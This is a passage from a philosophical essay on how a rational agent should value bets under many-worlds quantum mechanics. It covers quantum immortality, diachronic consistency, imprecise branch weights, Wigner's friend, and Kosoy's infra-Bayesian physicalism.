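Papineau sees no reason to think that a rational agent should consider only its living successors rather than all future branches. Considering only living successors would be a poor general rule, since people care about many things they will never experience, such as what happens to their garden after they die. He also thinks the argument for immortality makes a mistake about timing, which he calls "premature renormalisation". A survivor of S knows that she is alive, so she can divide the weight of her branch by the total weight of the branches with survivors, which gives 0.01/0.01 = 1. The agent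 isn't entitled to do this before the measurement, when survival has a weight of only 0.01.

Carroll argues that many people find the prospect of sudden death bad in itself, and that the branches where it happens are as real as the others. He adds that a survivor's good fortune doesn't compensate the successors who die, because after branching they are different people. On its own, that last point would also count against bets like act B, where one successor's £100 doesn't compensate the one who gets nothing. Yet an agent that follows the Born rule accepts such bets if the prize is good enough.

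Wallace endorses Papineau's argument but doesn't claim to have a decisive one of his own. He thinks that if the inability to experience death were a reason not to expect it, people in a single world shouldn't expect to die either. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* replies that only many-worlds guarantees a survivor somewhere. It also argues that Wallace's theorem can't settle the dispute, because the theorem determines how an agent should rank acts once it has decided which outcomes count, and the dispute is over whether the agent's own death counts.

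An agent that averages only over the branches where it survives violates Wallace's axiom of diachronic consistency, which requires its preferences to agree with those of its successors. Suppose the agent gets £0 on half the branch weight, and its successors on the other half choose between £40 for certain and a bet that pays £100 on a tenth of their weight and kills them on the rest. Assume each extra pound has the same value. The successors value the bet at £100, so they take it. The original agent averages over all the living branches, which have a weight of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 if the successors bet. It therefore values the whole act at (0.05 × 100)/0.55, or about £9, if they bet and at £20 if they take the £40, so it wants them to refuse the bet.

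The agent can restore agreement with its successors by evaluating one stage at a time. It then values the bet at £100 for the successors who choose, and the whole act at £50, the average of £0 and £100. But a single measurement with three results could lead to the same final state, and the agent would value that measurement at £9. Its preferences now depend on the route to a state, which violates state supervenience. A defender of quantum immortality may say that these axioms were never meant for agents whose successors can cease to exist, but the successors who disagree with the original agent are all alive when they disagree.

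### What refusing costs

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* first considers someone who has already survived ten rounds, each with a weight of one half on survival. Papineau denies that this supports many-worlds, because the survivor has learned that she survived, rather than just that someone did, and her survival was no more likely in many worlds than in one.

The philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning against a popular explanation of why the constants of physics permit life, which is that there are many universes with different constants and we could only find ourselves in a hospitable one. White replies that the existence of other universes doesn't make this one any more likely to be hospitable. Someone who accepts Papineau's argument seems to have to accept White's too, but Papineau, Carroll and Wallace have shown some sympathy for explanations of the kind White rejects.

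The other drawback concerns personal identity. If Parfit is right about survival, then after the ten rounds "I" could refer only to the survivor, so "I am the survivor" tells her nothing new. For it to be informative, Papineau seems to need a further fact about who she was all along. Everettians who want a theory with nothing beyond the quantum state are reluctant to add such facts.

The method of planned bets gives Papineau's answer without such a fact. Before the first round, the agent decides what any survivor should pay for a ticket that pays £1 if many-worlds is true. Survivors have a weight of 1/1,024 if many-worlds is true and a chance of 1/1,024 if there is only one world, so survival should not change the price. An agent that already ignored its fatal branches would replace the many-worlds weight with 1, and would want survivors to treat their survival as strong evidence for many-worlds.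 Whether survival counts as evidence for many-worlds therefore depends on which branches the agent cares about beforehand.

On that question, *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* argues that opponents need either the same further facts about identity or a claim that rationality itself requires an agent to consider every branch. Without one of these, the paper argues, the attitude to S is a matter of preference. It supports this with a story about fusion reactors that, according to the best physics, should destroy the Earth within minutes, but have already run for twenty years. On the branches that remain, people gradually stop worrying, and the story suggests that their attitude is the one humans can live with. But the survivors of any deadly gamble will be those it hasn't yet harmed, so their calm is a poor guide for someone who still has to decide whether to switch the reactors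 on.

The money agent can accept this drawback more easily than these Everettians can, because it doesn't need to show that reason requires refusing S. Before it accepted many-worlds, it refused gambles like S, even though it would never have experienced being dead in a single world either. Requiring its new preferences to agree with its old ones on gambles preserves that refusal. An agent that had ranked only the three sums of money has no such refusal to preserve, and must at least add death to its list of outcomes.

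An agent that accepts S should reconsider its account of branching. It may have adopted the weights because it didn't know which future it would see, or because it cares about its successors. Neither reason covers the fatal branches, which it will never see and where it has no successors. It needs to care about what happens on a branch whether or not it exists there. Alice's will already required this, and even the version of quantum immortality that *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends allows such concern for other people. On that version, Alice can ignore the fatal branches when she considers her own experiences, but her daughter is bereaved on them, which is reason enough to refuse S.

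The argument also applies only to deaths that coincide exactly with the branching. In most real accidents, some successors survive with terrible injuries, so even an agent that counts only living branches has reason to cross the road carefully.

### Branches that do not separate

So far we have assumed that the agent can list its branches and their weights. But the number of branches has no exact value, and in *One world versus many* Kent argues that the weights don't either. If we draw the boundary between branches slightly differently, the total weight of "up" changes slightly too. Suppose an act gives £100 a weight somewhere between 0.5999 and 0.6001. The cautious agent gives up £40 for such an act when the weight exceeds 0.6, so here it has no definite preference between the act and the £40. It can't treat every such case as a tie, because a chain of near-ties can lead from one act to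 another that is clearly worse.

Kent takes this as an objection to Wallace's demand for a complete ranking. He also mentions the physicist Wojciech Zurek's worry that decoherence theory uses the Born rule to determine what the branches are, so an argument about agents on those branches can't derive the rule without already assuming it. For the money agent, the imprecision matters only when two acts are almost equally good, and the old model had the same difficulty with imprecise probabilities.

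A thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner raises a harder problem. Wigner's friend measures an electron with equal amplitudes for "up" and "down" inside a perfectly sealed laboratory. Nothing outside carries a trace of her result, so from Wigner's position the laboratory is in the state

√½ |up⟩ |friend saw "up"⟩ + √½ |down⟩ |friend saw "down"⟩

Wigner then measures the whole laboratory to determine whether it is in this state ("plus") or in the same state with a minus sign in the middle ("minus"). Quantum mechanics without collapse predicts "plus" with certainty. But if the friend saw "up" and believes that her measurement collapsed the state, she expects "plus" or "minus" with equal probability.

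Suppose the friend can have £40, or £100 if Wigner gets "minus". If she treats her own result as a finished branching, she gives "minus" a weight of 0.5. The bolder agent, which values each pound equally, then takes the bet and is certain to get nothing. The translation fails here because one act has two values, depending on whether the agent divides the state by the friend's record or by Wigner's result. Decoherence normally determines the division, but it hasn't yet done so in the sealed laboratory. This undermines the first step of the translation, which described each act by the weights it gives to outcomes. The operator form of utility would still assign the act a value, but only by using numbers that the old preferences never fixed.

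### Formal computational realism

Vanessa Kosoy, the alignment researcher who suggested that operator form, thinks the trouble comes from lacking a precise theory of what a physical theory should describe. Her own candidate is formal computational realism, formerly called infra-Bayesian physicalism. On this view, the basic facts are about computations and which of them the universe contains information about. For example, if someone works out the 700th digit of pi, the universe then contains that information. An agent is a computation too, so "a copy of me saw 'up'" means, roughly, that the universe contains information about what the agent's program does after seeing "up". In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel define an operation called the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about physics and computation and determines which computations the universe runs.

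*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies this to an agent with a memory tape that acts on a quantum environment and observes it. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the outcomes of each possible measurement on the whole system, but no joint probabilities for measurements that nobody can make together, such as those of an electron's spin along two different axes. The model keeps the Born rule for each measurement, allows every joint distribution consistent with it, and leaves open what the agent will do. The bridge transform then determines which copies of the agent exist.

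The result lies between the textbook account and many-worlds. Several copies that saw different results can exist at once, but some branches contain no copy, and the theory gives probabilities for which ones do. The theory allows the probability that an event has no observer to be close to 1 if the event is very unlikely under the Born rule, but only close to 0 if it is very likely. Kosoy says that, given decoherence, any statistical test that any copy can run will confirm the Born rule in the long run. That would answer Kent's worry about successors who see wildly unrepresentative records, if the framework is right about which successors exist.

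The framework also gives Wigner's friend a single answer. Suppose Wigner's result determines the losses and the friend chooses what to do after her own measurement. If she assumes collapse, she picks the wrong policy. If she uses the framework, she picks the policy that is best under quantum mechanics without collapse. Kosoy expects agents to have consistent expectations in all such cases, but she and her colleague have checked only this example and haven't proved the general claim. One commenter objects that Wigner and his friend disagree only about when the collapse happened, not about what either measured. But the friend has to bet before Wigner measures, so she needs the right prediction by then.

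The money agent should still hesitate to adopt this framework. The framework agrees with the Born rule only approximately, and it fails to agree in the smallest interesting example, which has one two-state system, two observations and two actions. Over a long run of choices, policies that are best under the Born rule are also best in the framework, as long as the agent can always recover from an early result. When the first result is irreversible, the framework typically gives the better branches more weight than the Born rule does. B is a single bet that can't be repeated, so the agent might value it too highly and break agreement on gambles in the case where its old preferences were clearest.

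The model is also simplified. It stipulates the separation between the agent and its environment and assumes that the agent's choices affect the physics, without explaining how an agent arises in a universe. The agent would have to express its goals in terms of computations, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* acknowledges that translating ordinary goals into this form can be difficult. A computation can include seeing £100 in one's account, but the agent wanted the money itself, so it would have to go through a second ontological crisis to resolve the first.

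Kosoy thinks the strongest objection to the framework is its monotonicity principle, which says roughly that running an additional computation can never make things worse. Most people would disagree, since they would count an additional person in agony as a loss. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, she wrote that every solution she knew required "biting a strange philosophical bullet". *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) drops the principle, but Kosoy says the quantum results still need to be rechecked for that version. Until someone does this, the framework has no tested way to express the preferences of an agent that minds leaving a successor with nothing.
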